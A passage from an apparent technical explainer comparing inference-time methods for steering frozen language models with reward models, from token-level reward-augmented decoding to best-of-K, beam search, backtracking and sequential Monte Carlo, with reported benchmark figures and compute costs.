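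Steered text differs from what the frozen model writes alone, so a reward model trained only on the frozen model's responses will have to score unfamiliar prefixes once it starts steering. To address this, Zhou and colleagues have the steered system write up to a random point and the frozen model write the rest. They train the reward model on the rewards of these mixed responses, then repeat the process with the improved reward model. The frozen model has to write the endings because the tilted value is an average over its completions.

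In another of their tests, the choice of value made little difference. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary language model training teaches the bad shortcut of picking a branch at random and following it to the end. Steering by expected reward and steering by tilted value both came close to perfect accuracy. This is to be expected when the first step settles the outcome, because the right branch then has the higher value by either definition.

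### Reward-augmented decoding on GPT-2 Large

In their main tests, published in 2023, Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. To test toxicity, they took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The reward model was the version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained on rated comments.

Perspective API, a publicly available toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Deng and Raffel took the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averaged these over all prompts. They also counted how often at least one of a prompt's continuations scored above 0.5. Both measures are demanding, since one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to give a prompt a bad result.

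They measured fluency by perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL. A perplexity of 12 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. They measured diversity as the number of different pairs of adjacent words divided by the length of the text.

| System | k | β | Average worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
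|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GPT-2 Large | – | – | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 20 | 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| | 20 | 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| | 20 | 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| | 20 | 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| | 50 | 10 | 0.267 | 6.9% | 16.9 | 0.84 |
| | 50 | 100 | 0.146 | 0.4% | 19.0 | 0.84 |
| | 50 | 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 32.8 | 0.79 |
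| DExperts | – | – | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO | – | – | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | – | – | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Raising β to about 100 greatly reduces toxicity with little loss of fluency. Beyond that, each further reduction in toxicity comes with a much larger loss of fluency. Raising k from 20 to 50 hardly affects toxicity but makes the text less predictable at every β, because the system then samples from less likely words.

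DExperts also leaves the language model frozen. It adjusts the logits with two further language models, one trained on toxic text and one on harmless text. Its output was much less fluent than that of reward-augmented decoding at a similar level of toxicity. Reward-augmented decoding did about as well as PPO and Quark, which retrain the language model, even though both had trained on scores from Perspective API, the classifier that judged the results. This comparison is rough because the classifier changes over time and the figures for PPO and Quark come from an earlier version.

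The sentiment tests used 10,000 prompts from web pages, a quarter of them negative, a quarter positive and half neutral. The hard cases are the prompts that steering has to work against. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews counted the positive continuations.

| System | Positive, steering up from negative prompts | Perplexity | Positive, steering down from positive prompts | Perplexity |
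|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GPT-2 Large | 0.0% | 11.4 | 99.1% | 11.4 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, k = 20, β = 30 | 43.9% | 16.7 | 50.0% | 17.8 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, k = 50, β = 60 | 63.6% | 39.2 | 28.8% | 40.1 |
| DExperts | 36.4% | 25.8 | 36.0% | 45.9 |
| PPO | 43.1% | 15.2 | 32.2% | 15.5 |
| Quark | 46.6% | 14.5 | 27.5% | 14.7 |

Reward-augmented decoding beat DExperts and produced the most positive text of any method, but that text was much less fluent. When steering positive prompts toward negative text, Quark about matched reward-augmented decoding's strongest setting and wrote far more fluently. Some of that advantage may come from Quark's training, which used the same classifier that graded the results. With neutral prompts, the methods performed similarly, at around 95 per cent positive.

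A larger k helps more with sentiment than it did with toxicity. At a β of 60, raising k from 20 to 50 increased the share of positive continuations after negative prompts from 53 to 64 per cent. After a negative prompt, the words that would make the text positive may not be among the 20 most likely.

Toxicity and sentiment often show in individual words, so they are well suited to steering one token at a time. Mudgal and colleagues tried token-level steering on two other goals, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the frozen model. It gained more reward than retraining for a given KL divergence when the reward was the length of the response, but offered little improvement over the other methods when the goal was a helpful and harmless reply. The prefix scorers were poor at identifying the preferred reply in that task, so weak scores may explain the result just as well as the token-by-token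 method does.

### The cost of scoring every candidate

The basic loop runs the reward model k times for each token of output. If the reward model reread the whole prefix each time, it would process about 101,000 tokens for a 100-token reply with k = 20.

Deng and Raffel avoid the rereading by using a reward model that reads only from left to right. Adding a token doesn't change the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the system can reuse its earlier computations and process only the new candidates. This reduces the total to 2,000 tokens. For a response of m tokens, the work grows with k · m instead of k · m². A reward model that reads in both directions can't save work this way.

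Deng and Raffel estimate the remaining overhead by counting arithmetic operations, at roughly two per weight for each token a network processes. The small reward model needs about 3.4 billion operations to score twenty candidates, and GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion to produce its logits, so steering takes 3.4 times as much computation as running the frozen model alone. LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, needs 129 billion operations per token, so adding the same reward model brings the total to only 1.03 times the original. The same calculation with 50 candidates gives about 7 times for GPT-2 Large and 1.07 times for LLaMA 65B. Steering also lowered toxicity in LLaMA, though less than in GPT-2 Large.

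These figures are not measured times. The frozen model cannot continue until the scores are ready, and the system has to store and copy results for every candidate. Deng and Raffel acknowledge that this takes up memory and slows generation.

Scoring ten candidates per token with a reward model as big as the frozen model should take 11 times as many operations as running the frozen model alone, but Rashid and colleagues found that generating summaries this way took about 15 times as long. Each summary needed about 600 runs of the reward model.

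Looking further ahead takes even longer. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) timed a method called DeAL, which extends each of ten candidates by eight more tokens before scoring it. DeAL took almost 17 times as long per token as the frozen model. ARGS, which scores the ten candidates without extending them, took 5.1 times as long and used up to 10.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.9 for the frozen model.

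### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

The reward model needs k passes because each candidate is part of its input. It can instead read only the prefix and output a score for every possible next token, just as a language model outputs a logit for each. Troshin and colleagues rebuilt reward-augmented decoding in this form and called it RAD-Q. Its score for a next token t is

h · w + h · W e(t)

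where

- h is the reward model's hidden state after the prefix, a list of d numbers;
- e(t) is another list of d numbers, which represents the token t;
- w is a trained list of weights, and W is a trained table of weights with d rows and d columns.

The first term scores the prefix, and the second estimates how much the next token will change that score. The first term is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the softmax and only the second affects the output. During training, Troshin and colleagues also push the second term towards zero for tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A token that the training data doesn't cover then keeps roughly the odds that the frozen model gave it. Without this step, the steered text was slightly less fluent.

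The design that makes RAD-Q fast also limits the scores it can produce. The right scores could be laid out in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every possible next token. RAD-Q computes each row from the d numbers in h, so every row it produces is a mixture of the same d patterns. The number of independent patterns in a table is its rank, so RAD-Q can't produce a table with a rank above d. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768, far below the number of tokens in its vocabulary.

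Troshin and colleagues use an example about names to show that some tasks need a higher rank. Suppose a system may name only certain people. In the labelled texts, some combinations of first and last name are allowed (1), others are blocked (0), and the rest never occur (?).

| Text so far ends in | "Ash" | "Bell" | "Cole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | 1 | ? | ? |
| "Ben" | 0 | 1 | ? |
| "Cara" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

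Whatever numbers replace the question marks, no row is a mixture of the other two, so the rank is 3. (The determinant of such a table is the product of its diagonal, which is 1, and a table with a lower rank would have a determinant of 0.) A list of 1,024 people built the same way has a rank of 1,024, which is more than GPT-2 Small's 768. When Troshin and colleagues trained both designs on such a list, the original reward model fitted it with an average squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001. RAD-Q's fit is less close than that number suggests, because nearly all the known scores are 0 and always predicting 0 would give an error of only about 0.002.

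The toxicity and sentiment data don't need such a high rank. Troshin and colleagues found tables with a rank of 767 that matched the labels in both datasets almost exactly, with average squared errors below 0.000001. Even the original reward model, which has no such limit on rank, produced scores with a rank below 768.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most long prefixes occur only once in the data. If a row has only one known score, filling the whole row with that score fits the data perfectly, and a table made of such rows has rank 1. The labels therefore don't show whether the true scores follow a simple pattern. Troshin and colleagues warn against assuming a low rank for every task. The one-pass design is riskiest where the right token depends on exact details of the context. After "A plumber will come on", for example, the right day depends on the booking.

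GenARM also scores all next tokens in one pass, so the limit applies to it too. Xu and colleagues proved that GenARM's form can represent any reward function, but Troshin and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a network that can produce any set of logits, which real networks of this design can't do.

The one-pass model did well on the two tasks it was built for. Troshin and colleagues trained one version on the labels and another on the original reward model's predictions. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large with k at 20. The last column compares the versions at settings where 43 to 44 per cent of continuations from negative prompts were positive.

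| Reward model | Worst toxicity and perplexity, β = 100 | Worst toxicity and perplexity, β = 300 | Perplexity at equal sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one pass per candidate | 0.149, 12.6 | 0.099, 19.1 | 17.4 |
| RAD-Q, trained on the original's predictions | 0.160, 12.7 | 0.097, 24.5 | 15.7 |
| RAD-Q, trained on labels | 0.143, 14.8 | 0.102, 45.8 | 20.1 |

The version trained on predictions nearly matched the original on toxicity at moderate steering strength and beat it on sentiment. It also stayed close to the original when steering LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The version trained on labels was less fluent, especially under strong steering. It therefore seems best to train the slow model first and then train the fast one to copy it, which adds work only before the system goes into use.

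*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* argues that a model with one output is easier to train than one that predicts a value for every possible next token, particularly with a large vocabulary. This may be why the labels alone are harder to learn from. However, the one-pass model of Rashid and colleagues learned directly from preference pairs and still beat slower methods, with about 53 runs per summary instead of 600. Its different prefix value may explain some of that lead.

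### Adding several scores

A builder who wants replies to be both helpful and brief can train a reward model for each and add both scores to the logits:

adjusted logit = logit + β₁ · V₁ + β₂ · V₂

Each score has its own steering strength, which the builder can change without retraining anything. Adding to a token's logit multiplies its odds, so the effects of the scores multiply. For example, if the helpfulness score doubles a token's odds and the brevity score halves them, the odds don't change.

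Mudgal and colleagues tested such a sum, but used it to choose among short blocks of text instead of single tokens. Steering for helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer. Adding a negative score for length kept them at their original length. A judge then preferred them to the frozen model's replies less often than before, so some of the gain had apparently come from length.

Adding scores is exact for expected rewards, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but it isn't exact for tilted values. Suppose that half of a prefix's completions are helpful but long, the other half are brief but unhelpful, and helpfulness and brevity each earn a reward of 1. Every completion then has a total reward of 1, so the tilted value of the total is 1. At a β of 5, the tilted value for each quality alone is 0.86, and adding them gives 1.73. This sum is too high because it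 includes most of the reward for each quality, although no completion earns both rewards.

Adding separate scores for toxicity, insults and threats would penalise the same words several times, because a threatening comment is usually toxic as well. In a one-pass model, each extra score adds little computation, since it needs only its own w and W.

The terms in the sum don't all have to come from a trained reward model. Kim and colleagues wanted frozen models to obey their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The housing association's system prompt might say that every reply should offer the tenant a date. Their method, SyRuP, takes the ten likeliest tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

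logit + 0.05 × reward + 2 × (logit − neutral logit)

The reward comes from a small network that reads the frozen model's hidden states and keeps the system prompt separate from the rest of the conversation. Kim and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 65,000 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same question, but the worse one follows a different system prompt. The network scores all possible next tokens at once, much as RAD-Q does, so it has the same kind of rank limit.

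The last part of the formula, the contrastive term, needs no training. The neutral logit is what the frozen model computes when a neutral text replaces the system prompt. Subtracting it from the original logit shows how much the system prompt has raised or lowered each token. Suppose "Tuesday" has a logit of 2.0 with the association's system prompt and 1.0 with the neutral text, while "soon" has 2.5 with both. The frozen model would choose "soon", but SyRuP, leaving the reward aside, gives "Tuesday" 4.0 and "soon" 2.5, and writes "Tuesday".

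Kim and colleagues tested the method on Multifaceted-Bench, a set of 921 questions with varied system prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses from 1 to 5. These are the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Method | Average grade | Time per token, relative to the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| SyRuP, reward only | 3.43 | 1.04 |
| SyRuP, contrastive term only | 3.68 | 2.02 |
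| SyRuP, both | 3.95 | 2.18 |
| GenARM | 3.74 | 2.80 |
| ARGS | 3.19 | 5.13 |

The untrained term contributed more than the trained one, but it doubled the running time because the frozen model has to run twice for each token. The trained reward added almost nothing to the running time. The gain from using both was slightly larger than the sum of their separate gains. ARGS, which scores prefixes with a reward model for complete responses, did worse than no steering. The grades fell when Kim and colleagues raised either of SyRuP's weights much beyond its best value.

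Multifaceted-Bench closely resembles the training data, so it is the most favourable test for the method. On IFEval, a program checks whether responses obey instructions such as a ban on commas. With SyRuP, the model followed every instruction in 41.2 per cent of prompts, up from 31.5 per cent. GenARM reached 41.0, and SyRuP did not differ significantly from any of the three rivals included in the significance tests. SyRuP's lead was larger when the user's instructions contradicted the system prompt. It followed the system prompt in 25.0 per cent of these conversations, compared with 9.6 for GenARM and 6.5 for the frozen model.

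The gains shrink as the frozen model improves. SyRuP raised the average grade by 0.70 for the smallest model and by about 0.4 for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but by only 0.16 for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion, which had already scored 4.36 without help. The method also needs the frozen model's hidden states as well as its logits, so it can't be used with most models that developers can only access through a paid API.

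## Choosing among whole responses or blocks of text

A builder who can't adjust the frozen model's logits can still sample several texts and choose among them. The simplest method, best-of-K, compares complete responses. Most of the other methods require the frozen model to continue from a supplied prefix.

### Best-of-K

Best-of-K has three steps:

1. The frozen model writes K complete responses to the prompt.
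2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The system returns the response with the highest score.

The frozen model uses K times its usual compute, but it can generate all the responses in parallel if the hardware allows. The reward model runs only K times, on finished texts like those in its training data. It can also use a different tokenizer from the frozen model. The main drawback is that the user sees nothing until every response is complete.

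K takes the place of the steering strength β. In the earlier example, the frozen model answers a complaint about a leak with a bare acknowledgement 60 per cent of the time, a promise to ring 30 per cent and a fixed appointment 10 per cent. Best-of-4 sends the acknowledgement only if all four samples are acknowledgements, which happens 13 per cent of the time. It sends the promise 53 per cent of the time and the appointment 34 per cent. The average reward rises from 0.42 to 0.70, at a KL divergence of 0.52. The tilted distribution reaches the same two figures when β is about 3.95, so best-of-4 is nearly optimal here. Mudgal and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-K is close to optimal more generally.

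K also limits how far the output can move from the frozen model. Let v be the share of the frozen model's responses that score below a given response. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between v = 0 and v = 1. The best of K samples falls below v only if all K do, which has probability v^K. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response at v by the derivative of v^K, which is K · v^(K−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

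∫ K · v^(K−1) · log(K · v^(K−1)) dv = log K − (K − 1)/K, integrating from 0 to 1

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 at K = 4 and 2.93 at K = 50. Its derivation assumes that no two samples are the same or have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound when samples can repeat, which is why the leak example has a divergence of 0.52 rather than 0.64.

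Doubling K adds at most 0.7 to the bound, so strong steering by this method requires many samples. Best-of-K also can't make any response more than K times as likely, because a response has to be sampled before it can be chosen. With K = 50, a response that the frozen model writes once in a thousand attempts is chosen at most once in twenty. A large K also makes it more likely that an error in the reward model determines which response is chosen.

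### Scorers trained on metrics and on checked answers

How much best-of-K helps depends on what the reward model can detect beyond what the frozen model's own probabilities show. Vassertail and Levy (2022), in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*, tested this with machine translation. They copied a translation model and trained the copy to predict the BLEU scores of the original's translations. The copy had no extra weights, and its only training data were the original's training set and the original's translations of that set. It then chose among five translations that the original had found by beam search. The usual method is to choose the translation with the highest average log-probability per token.

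| Method of choosing | English–German | English–Arabic | English–Russian | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 28.23 | 14.56 | 17.92 | 33.48 |
| Predicted BLEU | 28.51 | 14.71 | 17.91 | 33.96 |
| Both combined | 28.69 | 14.75 | 18.09 | 34.06 |
| True BLEU (a perfect choice) | 32.93 | 17.71 | 21.25 | 37.50 |

Even the combined score gained at most 0.58 BLEU, 5 to 14 per cent of the gain from a perfect choice. More training data didn't solve the problem, because the gains levelled off at about 64 sampled translations per sentence. Across all five candidates, the predictions correlated better with true BLEU than log-probability did, but they seldom led to a better top choice.

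Earlier rerankers had gained more, but they used larger pre-trained models or additional text. Vassertail and Levy suspect these extras explain the difference, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a builder should start from a reward model trained on data the frozen model wasn't trained on, such as other text or outside labels.

Labels for training a reward model can come from checking answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) took this approach in early work at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled several solutions to each school maths problem at a high temperature, scored them with a verifier and returned the highest-scoring one. They trained the verifier using only whether each solution had reached the right final answer. They compared this method with taking a single low-temperature solution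 from a fine-tuned model.

According to *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025), LEVER, a 2023 system for writing programs, runs each program it samples. A verifier then scores the program from its text, the task description and the result of running it. This makes it easy to reject a program that should return a date but returns an error message, even if its code looks plausible.

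### Choosing one block at a time

Block selection applies best-of-K repeatedly within a single response:

1. The frozen model writes K continuations of the current prefix, each M tokens long.
2. A prefix scorer scores the prefix with each continuation added.
3. The system keeps the best continuation, drops the others and starts again, until it keeps one that ends the response.

If the block length M equals the length of the whole response, block selection is the same as ordinary best-of-K. The frozen model generates about as many tokens with either method, but with block selection the user can see the first block while the model generates the second.

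The KL bounds for the blocks add up. A 256-token reply in blocks of 32 involves eight choices, so at K = 4 the bound is 8 × 0.64, or 5.1. Best-of-K would need about 440 complete replies to reach the same bound. Block selection can therefore steer much harder for the same amount of generation, but this helps only if the prefix scores are good.

Mudgal and colleagues tested block selection and best-of-K on the small PaLM 2 model that they had also steered token by token, with a prefix scorer built from the same model. In the first test, the reward was the logarithm of the response's length, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Block selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with K = 50. Both gave a better tradeoff between reward and KL divergence than the methods that retrained the language model. Their advantage may be even larger, because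 the comparison uses upper bounds on their KL divergence.

Block selection did much worse with the noisier scorer trained in the style of *FUDGE*, probably because at every block it can pick a continuation whose score is too high.

The second test measured helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model. Block selection improved results considerably more than token-level steering, which had helped little, but less than best-of-K. The ranking was similar for summaries of Reddit posts, where block selection beat IPO, a retraining method, but again fell short of best-of-K.

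In the conversation test, best-of-K used the full reward model, which was 71 per cent accurate, compared with 63 per cent for the prefix scorers used in block selection. The test therefore can't show whether choosing by blocks is itself worse. The length test suggests that the scorer was the problem, since block selection matched best-of-K when prefix scores were accurate. Blocks shorter than 32 tokens generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence.

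*Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports the opposite result for conversation, where block selection beat best-of-K. It compares the methods at equal computation instead of equal KL divergence, which favours block selection because it can steer harder with the same number of tokens. Its method also samples more candidates for the early blocks. For example, with twelve candidates for four blocks, it might sample six for the first block, then three, two and one. This schedule beat an even split, which beat sampling more candidates towards the end.

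The tests used eight frozen models and a budget equal to 30 complete responses. GPT-4.1 judged how often steered responses beat unsteered ones. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Blocks, more candidates early |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless replies | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Harmful questions | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8% | 86.1% |
| School maths problems | 55.1% | 64.4% |

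Block selection won 31 of the 32 comparisons. A tie doesn't count as a win, so the maths figures are hard to interpret when both responses may be correct. All the reward models were ready-made, so a builder can get useful results from block selection before labelling any data. The reward model for conversation had only 304 million weights.

### Beam search with a reward model

Beam search keeps several prefixes, whereas block selection keeps only one and so can't recover from a bad choice. After each block, the frozen model generates a few continuations of every prefix, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the best few, regardless of which prefix they extend. If it keeps two prefixes and generates two continuations of each, it produces as much text as best-of-4. With four prefixes and four continuations of each, it generates sixteen blocks at every step after the first.

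Wang, Zhou and colleagues used beam search to guide reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Their scorer, which has 1.5 billion weights, uses regression through classification to predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. To train it, they took partial solutions from four sizes of DeepSeek model, cut each one at four random points and had the smallest model finish the solution from each cut. A program checked the final answers. This produced 56 labelled solutions per problem and, after filtering, 2.5 million in total.

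The search generates text in blocks of 4,096 tokens, with two continuations of each surviving prefix. It ends with a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one solution reaches 15 with a score of 0.9, the vote returns 12.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem from the smallest DeepSeek model. The paper's abstract gives the top figure for 64 attempts, but its results table gives it for 256.

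| Scorer | Weighted vote on complete solutions | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5 billion weights | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Ready-made Math-Shepherd model, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Ready-made Qwen2.5-Math model, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A single attempt was correct 19.4 per cent of the time, and a simple majority vote with no scorer reached 39.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from sampling and voting. A scorer trained on the task's own labels and the frozen model's own completions added 3.5 points, and the search added another 2.5, which is three problems out of 120. The ready-made scorers barely improved on the majority vote, although they were more than four times as large. Wang, Zhou and colleagues think this is because the long solutions differed too much from those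 scorers' training data.

In one further test, choosing blocks at random while keeping the final vote lowered accuracy, so the scores do improve the search. In another, the system returned the single highest-scoring solution instead of voting, and the search had no clear advantage. This seriously limits the method for tasks such as the housing association's, because letters have no short final answer to vote on.

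The advantage over majority voting also shrank with stronger frozen models, from 5.9 points for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to 1.4 points for one with 14 billion. On one of the four sets, the larger model did better with majority voting, at 67.0 per cent against 59.6. Scoring added less than 1 per cent to the computation, since the scorer runs only once per block.

### Rejecting text and backtracking

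The methods so far write several candidates at every step, even when the first would have been fine. Rejection with backtracking writes one response and goes back only when a verifier predicts a mistake. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* describes the procedure:

1. The frozen model samples a token.
2. The verifier estimates whether the prefix can still lead to a valid response.
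3. If the estimate is too low, the system deletes the last few tokens and replaces them with the frozen model's most probable ones.
4. The system continues from there, and stops checking once it has used up a fixed number of corrections.

In theory, checking partial outputs can save an enormous number of tokens. Suppose that the only valid output is a string of twenty zeros, and that the frozen model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. On average, sampling whole strings until one is valid takes about 21 million tokens, while rejecting each wrong digit as it appears takes 40. The second figure assumes a verifier that can always tell whether a prefix is still worth continuing, which no real verifier can do.

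Rejection can also distort the distribution, even with a perfect verifier. If a string of three binary digits must contain at least one 0, the seven valid strings should be equally likely. The verifier accepts "1" and "11" because either can still become valid. It rejects only a third 1, so the probability of "111" goes to "110", which becomes twice as likely as any other valid string.

In the practical test, CodeLlama, a frozen model with 7 billion weights, had to write eight test cases for a simple Python function. The score was the share of requested test cases that were correct and different from one another.

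| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.660 | 0.042 |
| Blocks, best of 2 | 0.684 | 0.038 |
| Blocks, best of 8 | 0.559 | 0.038 |
| Backtracking, random verifier | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Backtracking, perfect verifier | 0.719 | 0.022 |

The trained verifier did almost as well as a perfect one, so the frozen model probably limited the score. However, the gain over ordinary sampling is not much larger than the standard error. The system could make up to four corrections of four tokens each, adding at most 16 tokens to a response of up to 384. Allowing ten corrections lowered the score to 0.692, perhaps because each correction gives the frozen model another chance to make a mistake.

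The verifier is a single linear layer trained on labels for correct and incorrect prefixes. It takes the frozen model's hidden states as input, so it needs very little compute but can't be used with services that return only text. A verifier that takes text as input could use the same procedure, but this would require running a second network after every token.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Beam search always drops the lowest-scoring prefixes, including some that would have ended well. Sequential Monte Carlo makes the choice random. It keeps a set of partial responses, called particles, and gives each a weight. After every block, it does the following:

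1. The frozen model extends each particle by one block.
2. The system multiplies each particle's weight by a factor that depends on its reward.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the system draws a new set from the old one, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and makes the weights equal again.

The effective sample size determines when to redraw. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, where the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. If the system redraws, the first particle gets 2.8 copies on average, but each of the others may still survive.

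If each factor is exp(β × the change in tilted value), the product of the factors for a finished response is exp(β × its reward), up to a constant. With enough particles, the output then follows the tilted distribution, which beam search does not guarantee.

*Sampling for Quality* adds a step for when redrawing leaves several copies of a poor particle. The system samples a new last block for each copy, then samples two continuations of the old version and two of the new. An accept-or-reject test compares the versions using the rewards of their continuations. The paper proves that a weight including expected future rewards predicts a response's final weight more accurately than one based on the prefix alone.

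The main tests used 16 particles. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, they gave these accuracies on competition maths (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, no continuations | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
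| Sequential Monte Carlo, with continuations | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| GRPO, which retrains the model on maths | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 is the fair baseline, because the Monte Carlo method uses the same temperature. Lowering the temperature to that level accounts for 13 of the 29 points gained on MATH500. The method's advantage over retraining also varies by model. For a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, retraining with GRPO scored 78.5 per cent on MATH500, against 78.2 for the Monte Carlo method.

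Existing reward models scored the reasoning in maths and science, and unit tests scored the programs. The paper doesn't say whether these unit tests differed from the official tests used to grade the results. If they were the same, the HumanEval figures measure how well the method finds programs that pass known tests, which is easier than writing correct programs without access to the tests.

In a further test on 82 HumanEval tasks, the full method reached 94 per cent with about 144,000 tokens per task, while best-of-K levelled off at 73 per cent. But best-of-K chose the program with the highest probability under the frozen model and did not use the unit tests. With the tests as its scorer, it would have succeeded whenever any sample passed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the more complicated method gains over best-of-K with the same scorer.

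### Rewriting the end of a response

Energy-based decoding starts from a complete response and revises it. Wang, Chen and colleagues, who include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed it in 2026 for models that have had no training in following instructions. They argue that choosing among independent samples is inefficient for such models, because most samples merely continue the prompt instead of answering it. Their system works as follows:

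1. The frozen model writes four responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system takes the best one as its current response.
3. It cuts the current response at a random point, keeps the text before the cut and has the frozen model write a new ending.
4. The reward model scores the result.
5. The system accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp(β × (new score − old score))), and otherwise keeps the old one.
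6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 twelve times and returns the current response.

The system first rescales the scores by subtracting the average of the first four and dividing by their standard deviation. If the four drafts of a reply score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.22. At the default β of 3.5, the system then always accepts a new version that scores above 0.8. It accepts one that scores 0.75 with a probability of 46 per cent, and one that scores 0.6 with a probability of 4 per cent. Accepting a slightly worse version sometimes leads to a better one later. However, when all four drafts score almost the same, the rescaling turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences into large ones.

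The test depends only on the reward because the frozen model's probabilities cancel. Suppose the old and new versions share the prefix u, and the old one ends in s and the new one in t. Under the frozen model, the probability of having the old version and then writing the new ending is p(u) · p(s|u) · p(t|u). The reverse move has the same probability, p(u) · p(t|u) · p(s|u). With this test, a long enough run samples from the tilted distribution.

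The cancellation is exact only if the choice of cut doesn't depend on the response. The published algorithm divides the current response into 12 blocks and cuts at a boundary, so the possible cuts can shift when the length changes. Twelve rewrites are also too few to guarantee samples from the tilted distribution, so judging the method by its results is safer.

For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, accuracy rose from 55.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH500 and from 41.5 to 62.2 per cent on HumanEval. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, where the score of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights rose from 8.8 to 44.5. The reward model was ready-made and had 0.6 billion weights. Larger versions, with up to 8 billion, did no better overall.

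Part of the improvement was in formatting. On MATH500, the share of Llama 3 responses that gave a final answer in the required format rose from 3.2 to 28.5 per cent, while accuracy rose only from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent. A model that already follows instructions has less room to improve its formatting.

Wang, Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with best-of-K, so it is unclear how much the rewriting helps. In their search for good settings, starting from the best of 25 responses gave 81.4 per cent accuracy, while the best choice of β or of the number of rewrites gave 79.2 per cent. Sampling more responses at the start may therefore be at least as useful as tuning the rewrites.

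The method is also slow, taking 8 to 35 times as long per question as ordinary sampling. The rewrites have to run one after another, whereas best-of-K can generate all its responses at once.

### Comparing the amount of work

The table estimates the work for one 256-token reply, with blocks of 32 tokens where the method uses them.

| Method | Tokens written by the frozen model | Texts scored |
|---|---|---|
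| Frozen model alone | 256 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Block selection, K = 4 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Beam search, 2 prefixes with 2 continuations each | 1,024 | 32 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 4 continuations each | 3,712 | 116 |
| Backtracking, up to 4 corrections of 4 tokens | up to 272 | up to 256 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 4 particles, no continuations | 1,024 | 32 |
| Energy-based decoding, 4 drafts and 12 rewrites | about 2,600 | 16 |

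The wait matters little to the housing association because nobody watches its letters being generated. Its reward model was trained on finished replies, and the association has no prefix scorer, so best-of-K is the sensible system to build first. If the association later tries a more complicated method, it should compare that method with best-of-K using the same number of tokens and the same reward model. The 2026 studies of sequential Monte Carlo and energy-based decoding lack this comparison.

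## When the output satisfies the reward model and not the task

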